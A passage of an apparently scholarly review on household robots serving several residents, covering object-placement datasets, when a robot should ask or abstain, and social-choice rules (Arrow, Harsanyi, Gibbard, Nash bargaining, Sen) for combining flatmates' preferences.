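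HOMER also lacks records of who used or owned each object. *Whose Is This?* (2026) therefore added users and owners, with some objects shared by several people, to test whether a program could work out which things were whose. The added people are generated as well. DynamicTHOR comes closest to being a dataset with several residents. *O-STaR* (2026) used it to test how well robots find objects that people have moved. Half of the dataset's 100 simulated scenes have one or two residents, and the other half have three or four. Objects are harder to find in scenes with more residents because people move them more often and in more complicated ways. A robot can do well on this test by predicting where objects are, without learning where anyone wants them.

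Data from real homes is hard to collect. *Break Out the Silverware* (2025), a study of where people store kitchen items out of sight, explains that pictures of homes often contain personal things that are hard to anonymise, and that it is hard to find enough volunteers. The researchers developed their method on public pictures of kitchens, for which hired annotators chose the most likely container for each item, and kept a smaller set from participants' homes for the final test. *LIVIN* (2026) offers detailed digital copies of homes that people live in, including how their objects are arranged. A copy of Alice and Liam's kitchen would show the spices in the corner, but not that Alice would rather have them in a cupboard.

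A dataset about two residents would raise a further privacy problem. Removing their names would protect them from strangers but not from each other, because both would recognise their own kitchen and could work out which answers were their partner's.

Newer work on personalisation has mostly addressed other questions. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) tests robots in more complicated rooms and on whether to leave an object unplaced, but a language model generated its users' preferences. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026) studies how a robot carries out a task for a particular person and includes only preferences that leave the task's goal unchanged, which excludes any disagreement about where a coat should end up.

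A fairly small study could show how much this gap matters. Researchers could photograph a couple's kitchen and ask each partner to arrange the pictured objects six times without seeing the other's choices, much as the workers did for PARSEC. A program could then learn from five of Alice's arrangements and try to predict her sixth and one of Liam's. If it did about equally well on both, a robot could treat the couple as one user in that kitchen without much harm. If it predicted Liam's arrangement no better than a stranger's, the robot would have to learn his preferences separately.

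## Studies of when a robot should ask or leave things alone

A robot that had learned Alice's and Liam's preferences separately would still be unsure where some objects belong. It could act on its best guess, ask one of them, or leave the object alone. The PARSEC test allows only guessing, because the program has to put every object somewhere. Several studies from 2026 add the other two options.

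### Objects with no place in the room

In *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, Collin and Ayub add "unplaced" to the surfaces a program may choose for an object. Their system, APOLLO, trains a small model from scratch for each user and room, using five of that user's earlier arrangements. The model gives every object and surface a list of 32 numbers. Training adjusts these numbers until each object's list matches those of the surface where the user put it and the things already there. For a new object, the model then estimates the probability of each place, including "unplaced".

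APOLLO calls a language model only when the two likeliest places are nearly tied. It measures this by the margin

*m*(*x*) = *p*₁(*x*) − *p*₂(*x*)

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities of the likeliest and second-likeliest places for object *x*. In tests on whole rooms, the threshold was 0.05. If the small model gave a scarf a probability of 0.40 for the closet and 0.37 for "unplaced", the margin would be 0.03 and the language model would decide. APOLLO never asks a resident. The language model knows a lot about scarves in general, but it can't know whether someone is about to wear this one.

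For these tests, Collin and Ayub created a benchmark called APOR. A language model simulated its 30 users, three for each of ten characters. One character displays as much as possible, one avoids high surfaces, and an "exclusionist" leaves out most objects. Each user arranged five rooms six times, and only about half of the available objects suited the room.

The designers also partly set how often abstaining was correct. They kept a random 40% of the objects that the language model had left unplaced and dropped the rest. This reduced the unplaced share to 17%, which implies it was originally about a third. Neither figure measures how many things a robot should leave alone in a real home.

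The table gives the share of correct decisions. ContextSortLM, the best of the earlier methods on PARSEC, could also answer "unplaced".

| Method | All objects | Objects with a place | Objects to leave unplaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Small model alone | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| APOLLO | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.47 |

APOLLO falls between the small model, which is better at abstaining, and the language model, which is better at placing, on both abilities. Its overall lead of 0.01 over the small model is negligible. In the test scenes, the share of objects to leave unplaced averaged about 30% across the ten characters, ranging from 3% for the one who displays everything to 72% for the exclusionist. A program that never placed anything would therefore score about 0.30 overall, better than ContextSortLM and not far behind APOLLO.

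On PARSEC, APOLLO scored 0.61, while the small model and ContextSortLM both scored 0.59. APOLLO consulted the language model for 23% of the objects there, compared with 57% in APOR.

APOR doesn't cover a case like Hallie's partner's coat. The program decides whether to give a spot to "unplaced" objects, which don't have one yet. It doesn't reconsider objects that are already on a surface, so it would treat a coat on the sofa as part of the room. The researchers deliberately put some of these objects in the wrong place, but only to see whether that would mislead the program about other objects.

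*RobotAgentBench* (2026) includes a tidying task in which the robot must put misplaced belongings away and leave correctly placed ones alone. However, the task gives the robot a "household memory" of where everything goes, and it never includes a misplaced item that the robot should leave alone because someone tolerates it for now, as Hallie does with the cords.

### Common places and personal ones

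A robot that is unsure where something belongs can also fall back on the common expectation. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Personalize Household Object Search*, tested when a robot looking for a lost object should do this. They asked 200 people where they kept 15 everyday things and how fixed each one's place was, from 1 (random) to 5 (fixed). An object's average rating is its rigidity, ρ. Toothbrushes and pillows scored high, phones and notebooks scored low, and mugs and keys came in between.

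The robot makes two guesses about which room to search. The common guess uses how often people in general keep the object in each room. The personal guess predicts the room from the resident's scores on five personality traits. The robot mixes them as follows:

*p*(room) = α *p*_personal(room) + (1 − α) *p*_common(room)

α = (4.3 − ρ) / 0.5, kept between 0 and 1

The robot uses only the common guess when rigidity is 4.3 or more, and only the personal guess when it is 3.8 or less. At 4.1, it gives the personal guess a weight of 0.4.

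In simulated homes, the mixture reduced a measure of search effort by 7.8% compared with the common guess alone. Using the personal guess every time reduced it by 7.3%, so deciding when to personalise added only half a percentage point. The mixture's reduction was largest, at 12%, for the objects with the least fixed places. These homes were partly synthetic too, because a language model trained on the survey answers generated the objects' movements.

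The participants also compared the two guesses without knowing which was which. Leaving out ties, they preferred the personal guess over the common one 28.4% of the time for objects with fixed places and 36.3% of the time for those with the least fixed places, such as phones and notebooks. The personal guess might have done better if it had used the resident's own past placements, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

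Rigidity can be a poor guide to whether a robot should personalise, because it measures whether an object stays put in one person's home, not whether people agree on where it goes. Nicola always keeps her batteries in the same kitchen bowl, so she would presumably rate their place as fixed, but most people would look for batteries somewhere else. If many people each had a different fixed place for batteries, the average rigidity rating would be high, and the robot would rely on the common guess when it was least useful.

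A wrong guess also does less harm in a search than in tidying, because a searching robot only visits an extra room, while a tidying robot moves the object to the wrong place.

### Questions while somebody tidies

*EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks the user questions. The user wears smart glasses that show the robot what the user is handling. When somebody drinks from a mug, for example, the system identifies what the robot might later do with it, such as fetching or washing it, and then which personal facts would matter: whose mug it is, what its owner drinks from it, and whether others may use it.

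A language model drops questions about anything the user has already explained, then scores each remaining question from 0 to 2 on both relevance to the current activity and usefulness to the robot. The system multiplies the two scores and asks the question with the highest product.

Eighteen people aged 19 to 33 each put away three boxes of five objects in a laboratory furnished like a home. With one box they chose what to tell the robot, with another the robot asked questions while they tidied, and with the third it asked afterwards. It could ask up to three questions per object. Participants then rated the experience from 1 (best) to 7 (worst).

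| Burden | User decides what to say | Robot asks afterwards | Robot asks during tidying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out what the robot still needs to know | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Having to recall the situation | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |

Overall workload hardly differed across the three conditions, and the differences in interruption were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.096). Eleven participants most liked being asked during the task, five preferred questions afterwards, and two preferred to decide for themselves. One complained that the robot was still asking about the first object when they had moved on to later ones. Another said they had no idea what the robot had remembered when it told them it had remembered an answer.

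The study is better evidence about answering questions than about what a robot learns from asking them. The objects belonged to Hu and colleagues, who asked participants to treat them as their own household's belongings, so "whose mug is this?" had no true answer. The researchers also did not measure how accurate or complete the robot's knowledge was.

The biggest improvement was in working out what information the robot still needed, which resembles the monitoring that Daminger found women usually do at home. But the glasses direct questions to whoever is handling the objects, so Hallie would hang up her partner's coat and also answer questions about it.

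In *Whose Is This?*, the program asked a simulated family of three only when it was unsure who owned something, but it still asked about 28 questions for 34 objects. With the answers, it identified the right owner or owners of 99% of the objects, compared with 57% without questions. The robot in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) spaces its questions out by penalizing interruptions most heavily just after the last one, but the same person may still have to answer them all.

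### What each mistake costs

A robot could avoid these interruptions by moving things without asking. In *Robots That Take Initiative*, Patel and Chernova (2026) tested this approach in the invented households of HOMER+. Earlier tests had compared a robot's moves with a fixed record of what the user did. In the new test, a language model played the user and could accept each move, undo it or take the object somewhere else.

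Under these conditions, an earlier method called STREAK made far more work than it saved. After subtracting the moves it saved, the moves the user had to undo equaled 160% of the actions the user would have taken without the robot. Patel and Chernova's method saved a net 17.7% of the user's actions, but in another 11.7%, the user had to fetch an object from somewhere the robot had wrongly put it. The researchers note that someone may have to search for a bowl on the wrong shelf, but they did not estimate how much effort that takes.

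A resident who notices a bowl is missing will look for it, but Jenny might never have looked for her letter about the swimming gala if a robot had filed it.

Doing nothing also creates a burden, but for someone else. If the coat stays on the sofa, Hallie has to move it or put up with it, and her partner gets his way although nobody has agreed to it.

The robot can compare these drawbacks using a method that *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) applies to robots that have failed at a task. The method assigns a penalty to every outcome, weights each penalty by the outcome's probability, and picks the action with the lowest total. Hallie's partner has either forgotten the coat, in which case the closet would suit them both, or is about to wear it. Let *p* be the probability that he has forgotten it. The penalties below are invented and are in minutes of somebody's time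 or annoyance.

| Action | Coat forgotten | Coat about to be worn | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move it to the closet | 0 | 10 | The partner, who has to search for it |
| Leave it on the sofa | 4 | 0 | Hallie, who moves it or puts up with it |
| Ask the partner | 1 | 1 | The partner, whom the robot interrupts |

If he answers truthfully and the robot acts on his answer, the expected costs are

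move: 10(1 − *p*)  leave: 4*p*  ask: 1

When *p* is 0.6, moving the coat loses an average of 4.0 minutes, leaving it loses 2.4 and asking loses 1, so the robot should ask. With these figures, it should leave the coat if *p* is below 0.25, move it if *p* is above 0.9, and ask in between. If a question took 3 minutes, the robot should never ask, because the better of the other two actions never loses more than about 2.9 minutes on average.

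The robot can also wait. Suppose that four times in five, someone about to wear the coat would have taken it within two hours. If it is still there after two hours, the probability that he has forgotten it rises from 0.6 to

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.88

If we assume the same for the next two hours, the figure rises to 0.97. The robot could then move the coat without asking anyone, but Hallie would already have been looking at it for four hours.

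All this depends on a reasonable estimate of *p*. The six open vision-language models that Pathak and Krishna tested were poor at judging their own diagnoses of why a robot had failed. Their stated confidence was unrelated to whether they were right, and they asked for help about as often when the penalty for asking was four times as high. These models were fairly small and stronger ones may do better, but a robot would still be safer basing *p* on how often its past guesses in this home were right.

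### When the person asked is not the person affected

Suppose the partner is asleep and the robot asks Hallie instead. She doesn't know his plans, so say her answer is right 70% of the time. When she is wrong, the robot either leaves a forgotten coat or hides one he needs. With *p* at 0.6, the expected cost is

1 + 0.3 × (0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 10) = 2.92

That is more than the penalty of 2.4 for leaving the coat alone. Asking her takes a minute of her time, just as asking him would take a minute of his, but her answer is less useful. She may also tell the robot what she wants, regardless of what he needs.

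It also matters whose inconvenience the robot counts. If it counts only Hallie's, it will always move the coat, because moving it doesn't inconvenience her, even if her partner will almost certainly need it in five minutes, while a robot that counts only his will never touch it. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) proposes a similar table of penalties for deciding whether a robot should carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse. For example, the penalty is 20 for executing an unsafe instruction and 4 for refusing a clear one. Derner says that these values express a preference and are not estimates, and leaves them to the robot's operator. At home, the account holder would probably fill in the table, and so would decide how much another resident's lost coat matters.

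Some systems are designed to decide without consulting the person affected. *COMMET* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that has to put an apple in a sink where someone is washing their hands. It can wait, go to another sink, ask its user for help or tell the person to leave. The robot chooses without asking the person at the sink. It relies on how its user answered a set of example conflicts and how urgent the user said they were. If the user is in a hurry, the researchers think the robot should tell the person to leave.

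Earlier work on ownership gave absent people some protection. In *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018) taught a robot to refuse when one person told it to throw away another person's object. The robot obeyed, however, once the person giving the order claimed to own the object.

When the robot can't reach the affected person, it could keep a list of what it has moved that anyone can check. If hiding a coat he needs then lost him 2 minutes instead of 10, the expected loss from moving it would fall from 4.0 minutes to 0.8, which is less than the loss from asking him. The list would not help with Jenny's letter, because she would have no reason to check it.

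The robot should ask the partner whether he is going out soon, because only he can say. But Hallie uses the sofa too, and even if each resident had a right to decide about their own belongings, that would not settle what may be left on shared furniture. The robot would have to ask both of them whether coats may lie on the sofa at all, and they might give different answers.

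## Rules for combining residents' preferences

A robot that asks everyone and gets different answers needs an aggregation rule. Consider three flatmates who disagree about where to keep the blender. Ana likes clear worktops, and she is the account holder because she set up the robot. Ben makes a smoothie every morning. Chloe uses the blender now and then. Each of them scores three places from 0 to 10, with these invented results:

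| | Counter | Cupboard | Pantry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Ben | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Chloe | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 16 | 12 | 18 |

Where the blender goes depends on the rule:

- Majority of first choices. Ben and Chloe both like the counter best, so it goes on the counter.
- Equal sum. The pantry has the highest total, 18.
- Best worst case. The robot looks at the lowest score each place received and picks the place where that score is highest. Somebody gave the counter a 0 and somebody gave the cupboard a 0, but nobody gave the pantry less than 5, so the pantry wins.
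- Account holder. Ana wants the cupboard, so it goes in the cupboard.

The robot could also give Ana's scores more weight without letting her decide alone. If her weight is *w* and everyone else's is 1, the cupboard's total is 10*w* + 2 and the pantry's is 6*w* + 12, so the robot would choose the cupboard once *w* exceeds 2.5. Ana would then get her first choice as if she had given an order, though the robot would still ask Ben and Chloe for their scores. Some AI agents rank users strictly by authority, which works like giving the higher-ranked user an unlimited weight.

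### Votes and stakes

Residents prefer the counter to the pantry by two to one. But Ben gains only 3 points from the counter and Chloe gains 1, while Ana loses 6. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes Brighouse and Fleurbaey's result that, when there are two options, weighting each person's vote by how much they stand to gain or lose produces the highest total. Weighted this way, the pantry beats the counter by 6 to 4. Giving each person one equal vote does as well only if everyone has about the same at stake.

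For small matters, a robot might reasonably assume that all residents have equal stakes and count each person's vote equally. But in a home with two residents, every disagreement is a tie, so voting would never settle what to do with Hallie's partner's coat.

Rankings have a more general limit. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method of turning people's rankings into a group ranking can meet five conditions at once. It should accept any set of rankings, always produce a consistent order, follow unanimous preferences, compare two options using only how people rank those two, and never let one person decide everything. Majority voting can fail to produce a consistent order. Suppose the flatmates had these rankings instead:

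- Ana: counter, pantry, cupboard
- Ben: pantry, cupboard, counter
- Chloe: cupboard, counter, pantry

Majorities would then prefer the counter to the pantry, the pantry to the cupboard and the cupboard to the counter, so a robot that followed each vote in turn would keep moving the blender indefinitely. Scores avoid Arrow's result because they contain more information than rankings, but to add them, the robot must treat one person's points as comparable with another's.

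### Harsanyi's case for adding scores

The economist John Harsanyi defended adding scores in two ways. One was to imagine choosing with an equal chance of being any of the people affected. Someone who might turn out to be Ana, Ben or Chloe would expect an average of 5.3 points from the counter, 4 from the cupboard and 6 from the pantry, so they would choose the pantry. *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes him as concluding that a rational person judging impartially would rank situations by everyone's average utility, his term for what the scores measure.

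His other argument is a theorem with three assumptions:

1. Each resident's scores reflect how they would choose between gambles. Ana's 6 for the pantry means that she likes it exactly as much as a 60% chance of the cupboard and a 40% chance of the counter.
2. The household as a whole judges gambles in the same way, so it values a gamble at the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities.
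3. If every resident is indifferent between two options, so is the household.

The third assumption means that the household's value for an option can depend only on the residents' scores. The second then requires those scores to be combined as a weighted sum. The theorem doesn't set the weights, so Ana's could still be 3. Equal weights come from the equal chance of being any resident.

The best-worst-case rule conflicts with the second assumption. If a coin toss decides between the counter and the cupboard, somebody ends up with 0 either way, so the rule gives both results a value of 0. Before the toss, however, Ana and Ben each expect 5 points and Chloe expects 4, so the rule gives the toss itself a value of 4. A defender of the rule could answer that a toss can be better than either of its results because it is fairer than choosing who loses, as people who settle quarrels by tossing coins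 seem to believe.

A common objection to the sum is that nobody can compare Ana's points with Ben's. The first assumption describes Ana's choices, which would be the same if she had scored the three places 0, 30 and 18. But with those scores, the cupboard would win by 32 to 30. Tripling her scores has the same effect as giving her a weight of 3, so choosing the units for each resident's scores also sets that resident's weight.

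The robot could rescale the scores so that everyone's favourite place gets 10 and their least favourite gets 0. Chloe's scores would become 10, 0 and 7.5, and the pantry would still win, but only by 20.5 to 20. This is a poor way to treat Chloe's answer, because she indicated in her original scores that she didn't care very much.

In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng argues that it makes sense to compare happiness between people. He draws on the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth, who proposed using the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice as a common unit. In principle, one could count how many of these units separate storing something on the counter from storing it in the cupboard, for Ana and for Ben. The method would favour people who are more sensitive to small differences, and in many homes they already get their way because they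 tidy first.

A robot can't count such steps, but it may not need to. With the others' scores fixed, the pantry has the highest total as long as one of Ana's points is worth between two-thirds of a point and two and a half points on anyone else's scale. A rough judgement is enough to establish that. If the robot can't make even a rough judgement, it could compare people's reasons instead. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) proposes a system that does this by weighing users' arguments.

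### Exaggerated scores

Residents who know that the robot adds their scores may stop reporting them honestly. If Ben gives the pantry a 0 instead of a 7, its total drops to 11 and the counter wins with 16. Ben gets a place worth 10 to him instead of 7, and Ana gets one worth 0 to her instead of 6. Any score below 5 would work for Ben if Ana reports honestly. If he gives a 0, she can't reverse the result by exaggerating, because even a 10 from her would bring the pantry's total only to 15.

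The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that under any rule that involves no chance, has three or more possible outcomes and doesn't let one person decide alone, somebody can sometimes gain by misrepresenting what they want. The account-holder rule avoids this problem because Ana has no reason to lie and nobody else's answer matters. A majority vote between two places also avoids it, but somebody has to choose the two places first.

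The theorem shows only that a problem arises in some situation, and a rule may work well in others. Given the scores in the table, nobody can gain by lying about their first choice. But suppose Chloe liked the pantry best. Each place would then have one vote, and if the robot broke the tie at random, Ana would get 5.3 points on average. She could guarantee herself 6 by voting for the pantry instead.

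There is an exception when the options form a line and everyone likes them less the further they are from their favourite in either direction. The blender fits this pattern. From easiest to reach to most hidden, the options are the counter, the pantry and the cupboard, and each flatmate's scores fall with distance from their favourite. If the robot asks for everyone's favourite and chooses the middle one, nobody can gain by lying. The favourites are the counter, the counter and the cupboard, so the robot chooses the counter. Ana still gets 0 points, and the rule ignores how strongly people feel.

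Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, applied Gibbard's theorem to robots that learn by watching several people, whom they call principals. Suppose a robot copies the average of what Ana and Ben do. Ben would like the blender to be out for 60% of the day and Ana for 20%. If both behave naturally, the robot leaves it out for 40%. Ben can get his 60% by leaving it out all day, because the average of 100 and 20 is 60. In general, his best demonstration is

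number of people × his ideal − the sum of what the others show

or as close to that as he can get. Fickinger and colleagues showed that a computer can work out this kind of demonstration quickly even in more complicated settings. Ana could respond by never leaving the blender out, which would bring the average down to 50%. Both would then be behaving in a way that neither likes, and the robot would have learned little about either of them.

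In an earlier paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) tested this in a small simulated world with two people. The second person did best by acting naturally when the two wanted similar things, but did better by acting out a false preference when their wishes differed sharply.

Pretending has a drawback, however, because Ben has to live with a blender that is out all day. Fickinger and colleagues call an arrangement "collegial" if people get enough of their benefit from their own actions to keep them honest. Suppose Ana chooses where the blender goes for one week, and the robot chooses for the next. In the three-way tie, honestly choosing the cupboard would give her 10 points in the first week and an expected 5.3 in the second. Pretending to prefer the pantry would give her 6 points each week, so she is better off being honest.

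For votes with three people, three options and random tie-breaks, the researchers calculated that a third of all possible preferences give a voter a reason to lie. The share falls to a ninth if people's own actions count as much to them as the robot's. If scores are whole numbers up to 10, people's own actions would have to count more than ten times as much as the robot's to remove every incentive to lie. A liar would then lose more than ten points and gain at most ten. That could mean residents put the blender away themselves for more than ten weeks for every week the robot does it, which leaves little reason to have the robot.

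Honest demonstrations are also incomplete, because they show only each person's first choice. Ana would put the blender in the cupboard, and Ben and Chloe would put it on the counter. Nobody would put it in the pantry, the place with the highest total. Fickinger and colleagues proved that a robot that learns only people's favourites can keep choosing badly for the group no matter how long it watches. They suggest that the robot carry out a person's choice only the first time that person makes it, so that people have to reveal their second and third choices as well. In a shared home, the person who does most of the tidying would also have to leave the blender alone long enough for the others to show the robot where they want it.

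### What happens if nobody agrees

Instead of letting the robot combine their scores, the flatmates could negotiate. The mathematician John Nash proposed that negotiators should choose the option with the highest product of gains, each measured from what that person would get without an agreement. Pollak (2005), in *Bargaining Power in Marriage*, gives the formula for a husband and wife:

*N* = (*U*_h − *U*\*_h)(*U*_w − *U*\*_w)

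Here *U*_h and *U*_w are how well off each spouse is under a proposed agreement, and *U*\*_h and *U*\*_w are how well off they are under the fallback, which economists often call the threat point. With three flatmates, the product has three factors. Anyone who would be worse off under the agreement than under the fallback refuses it.

Suppose the blender stays where it is until all three residents agree to move it. If it starts in the cupboard, Ana already has her 10 points, so she rejects the counter and the pantry. If it starts on the counter, Ben rejects every change. If it starts in the pantry, Ana blocks the counter and Ben blocks the cupboard. So the blender never moves from where it starts, although the pantry has the highest total.

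Now suppose the robot locks the blender away until they agree, which is worth 0 to everyone. The products are

counter: 0 × 10 × 6 = 0
cupboard: 10 × 0 × 2 = 0
pantry: 6 × 7 × 5 = 210

and the pantry wins. A gentler fallback would also work. If the robot would otherwise pick one of the three places at random, Ana, Ben and Chloe could expect 5.3, 5.7 and 4.3 points, and each would prefer the pantry.

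Nash's method doesn't require comparing one person's points with another's. If Ana triples all her scores, every product triples and the same place wins. Its weakness is that it favours whoever loses least if residents can't agree. A robot that responds to disagreement by leaving the blender where it is therefore favours whoever last put it away, even though abstaining may seem neutral.

In the earliest bargaining models of marriage, the fallback was divorce. Pollak doubts that this explains everyday decisions, since few people would threaten to divorce over what to have for dinner. In *Separate Spheres Bargaining and the Marriage Market*, Lundberg and Pollak (1993) proposed a different fallback, in which the couple stay married but stop cooperating, and each does the jobs that traditional gender roles assign. The economist Theodore Bergstrom called this "harsh words and burnt toast". If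 Ana and Ben were married and custom made the kitchen her job, without an agreement the blender would go in the cupboard, as Ana wants, but she would also have to do the kitchen work.

Pollak (2007), in *Bargaining Around the Hearth*, describes evidence for this kind of model. A change to the British child allowance in the late 1970s transferred money from husbands to wives in two-parent families. Spending on women's and children's clothes rose relative to spending on men's. If divorce were the fallback, the transfer should have made no difference. The couples need not have argued about clothes, because bargaining in these models can be tacit. Ana might get the cupboard without any discussion because Ben knows what would happen if he objected.

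A robot could change how well each resident would manage if cooperation broke down. Pollak argues that being good at housework gives a spouse bargaining power, because that spouse would manage better in that situation. A robot that did the same work for everybody would reduce this advantage. If it obeyed only Ana, the account holder, it would give the advantage to her. Lundberg and Pollak's later work on couples choosing a city to live in found that a big early decision can go badly if it affects who has more power afterwards. Ben could likewise expect Ana to control the robot and refuse to buy it, even though it would help all three flatmates. He would have less reason to refuse if the flatmates could contest its settings from the start.

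### Rooms and things of one's own

The flatmates can avoid many of these negotiations by giving each person control over some of the space. In *Unpacking the Household*, Ellickson (2006) describes housemates who give one person almost complete control over a bedroom, or special rights to a chair, a television or a parking space. The others lose free use of that space but no longer have to agree about it. Such rights can arise without discussion. If only one person keeps using a space, the others may come to treat it as that person's. A robot could accidentally create such a right by repeatedly returning Ben's things to the same corner of the counter.

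There is a strong case for personal control even against a majority. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) describes someone who wants pink walls while most of the community would prefer white. He holds that society should allow the pink walls, but he also proved that this kind of freedom can conflict with giving people what they all want.

Suppose Ben owns a poster for a horror film, and it could hang in Ana's room, in Ben's room or nowhere. Ana thinks nobody should hang it, but she would rather have it in her own room than let Ben lie awake looking at it. Ben would most like it to be in Ana's room, because he thinks she needs more excitement. From best to worst, they rank the options as follows:

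- Ana: nowhere, her room, his room
- Ben: her room, his room, nowhere

Each of them has the final say about their own walls. Ana prefers nowhere to her room, so nowhere must rank above her room. Ben prefers his room to nowhere, so his room must rank above nowhere. Both of them prefer her room to his, so her room must rank above his. Put together, the order is

her room > his room > nowhere > her room

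and no option is best. Hanging the poster in Ana's room overrides her say, leaving it down overrides Ben's, and hanging it in Ben's room gives them something that they both like less than her room.

One reply is that people's wishes about somebody else's room shouldn't count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such wishes "meddlesome". If the robot ignores them, it hangs the poster in Ben's room. But meddlesome wishes are common in homes, and some are kind, such as a parent's wish to keep a child's bedroom floor clear of Lego.

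Critics also object to the way Sen defines a right. They think Ana's right to her walls lets her decide what to do with them, but doesn't require the household's ranking to follow hers. If Ana and Ben each control their own walls, Ana leaves hers bare and Ben puts the poster on his. The cycle disappears, but both would still prefer the poster in Ana's room.

They could also make a deal in which Ana hangs the poster in her room and Ben leaves his own wall bare. Ana might be tempted to take it down later, since she would most like it to hang nowhere. But Ben would then hang it in his room, the outcome she likes least, so she has a reason to keep it up. The deal can last without enforcement as long as Ben can get the poster back. A robot shouldn't enforce it, because Ana would lose control of her own walls if the robot kept rehanging a poster she had taken down.

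A robot that looked only for unanimous preferences could put the poster in Ana's room without asking her, because she and Ben both prefer her room to his. For private rooms, the robot should let the occupant decide what goes there and whether to make any agreement about it. The blender is harder because it is in a shared space, so all three residents have to live with wherever the robot puts it.

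### Taking turns and trading

The flatmates could take turns. Ellickson mentions that a household may grant somebody special rights to a chair or a television only at certain times. If each of them chose the blender's place for one week in three, it would spend two weeks on the counter and one in the cupboard. Ana would average 3.3 points, Ben 6.7 and Chloe 4.7. All of them would do better with the blender permanently in the pantry, which gives them 6, 7 and 5 points, and they would always know where to find it.

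Taking turns works better when there is no acceptable compromise. If everyone gave the pantry a 3, each flatmate would get a higher average from taking turns. A robot makes this easier because it can move the blender every Sunday without anyone remembering to ask. It could change something like the angle of an armchair several times a day.

Trading can help when the fallback blocks any change to one object. Suppose the blender is in the cupboard, the shoes are by the front door, and nothing moves unless everyone agrees. Ana wants the shoes in the hall closet, Ben prefers them by the door, and Chloe doesn't mind. The table shows how many points each change would bring.

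| | Blender to the pantry | Shoes to the closet | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −4 | +7 | +3 |
| Ben | +7 | −3 | +4 |
| Chloe | +3 | 0 | +3 |

Ana would refuse to move only the blender, and Ben would refuse to move only the shoes, but all three gain if they agree to both moves. A robot that asks about one object at a time would never find this trade. A robot that knew everyone's scores could propose it, but Ben would then have a reason to exaggerate how much he likes the shoes by the door.

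People who live together already trade in this way, mostly without spelling it out. Ellickson argues that they exchange favours and keep a rough mental account of who has done what for whom. He also thinks close friends and couples avoid written agreements because asking for one suggests distrust. Even a legal guide for unmarried couples that he quotes leaves out everyday matters, such as who walks the dog and "whose art goes in the living room". A robot needs precise instructions, so the flatmates would have to spell out more than they are used to, but the robot doesn't have to show them a running score. If Ben could see he was eleven points behind, he might demand repayment for favours he would otherwise forget.

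### Vetoes

Some objections shouldn't be outweighed by other residents' preferences. Suppose Ben can't lift a heavy blender down from the cupboard because of a shoulder injury. The strongest objection he can enter is a score of 0, but if Ana's weight is 3, the cupboard still beats the pantry by 32 to 30. A veto removes the cupboard before the robot adds up the scores, just as a safety rule rules out the food shelf for bleach. The pantry then wins, even with Ana's extra weight.

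An allergy can also justify a veto. If Ben grinds nuts in the blender and Ana has a severe nut allergy, she could veto keeping it on the counter where she prepares her food, even though two of the three residents rank that spot first. If a toddler too young to score anything lived in the flat, the adults might have to rule out low shelves on the child's behalf because of the blades.

Because vetoes are powerful, people may want to use them for ordinary dislikes. Ana could say that a cluttered counter gives her headaches, and that might be true. If the robot required proof, she would have to show medical records to her flatmates or the robot's manufacturer, but anyone could block anything if it accepted every claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rule that treats two options as tied unless everyone prefers the same one. Under this rule, all three places for the blender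 would tie, because the residents don't all agree on which is better in any pair.

A reasonable compromise is to accept health and safety vetoes without proof but keep them narrow. Ben's veto would rule out storing heavy things above shoulder height, but it wouldn't entitle him to the counter. The robot could tell the others that the cupboard was unavailable without saying whose veto it was or why, though in a flat of three they could probably guess.

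### Children, lodgers, guests and carers

All these rules assume that someone has already decided whose scores to include. Suppose Ben's eight-year-old daughter lives in the flat too. She can reach the counter but not the pantry shelf, so she gives the counter 10, the cupboard 0 and the pantry 3. If her scores count as much as an adult's, the counter beats the pantry by 26 to 21. The blender moves from the pantry to the counter as long as her scores count more than two-sevenths as much as an adult's.

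The argument for counting a child's preferences fully is that she uses the kitchen every day and can't move out. Ellickson argues that freedom to leave protects people from exploitation by others in the household, but he deals only with adults. Pollak points out that his analysis omits the complications children bring, even though Ellickson's main example, an invented household, includes a seven-year-old. Children have less power than anyone else in the home, so a robot that ignored their preferences would make their position worse.

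The case against giving her a full vote is that adults are responsible for her safety and have to deal with the consequences. She may not see why a blender within her reach is dangerous. A full vote for her could also give Ben a second vote if he told her what to say, and a couple with three young children could be outvoted. It makes more sense to separate her interests from her vote. The robot could consider how easily she can reach things she is allowed to use, and let her decide about her own shelf and belongings. It could also give her more say in shared spaces as she gets older, while adults would still decide where blades are kept.

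Lodgers raise the question of whether ownership should count. Suppose Ana owns the flat and Chloe rents a room from her. Without Chloe's preferences, the pantry would still win the sum by 13 to 10, but the majority vote would become a tie. Ana can argue that she has put her money at risk, will probably live there longest, and told Chloe the house rules before she moved in. Chloe can answer that she cooks there every night, and that Ana's power to end the tenancy already makes it hard for her to object.

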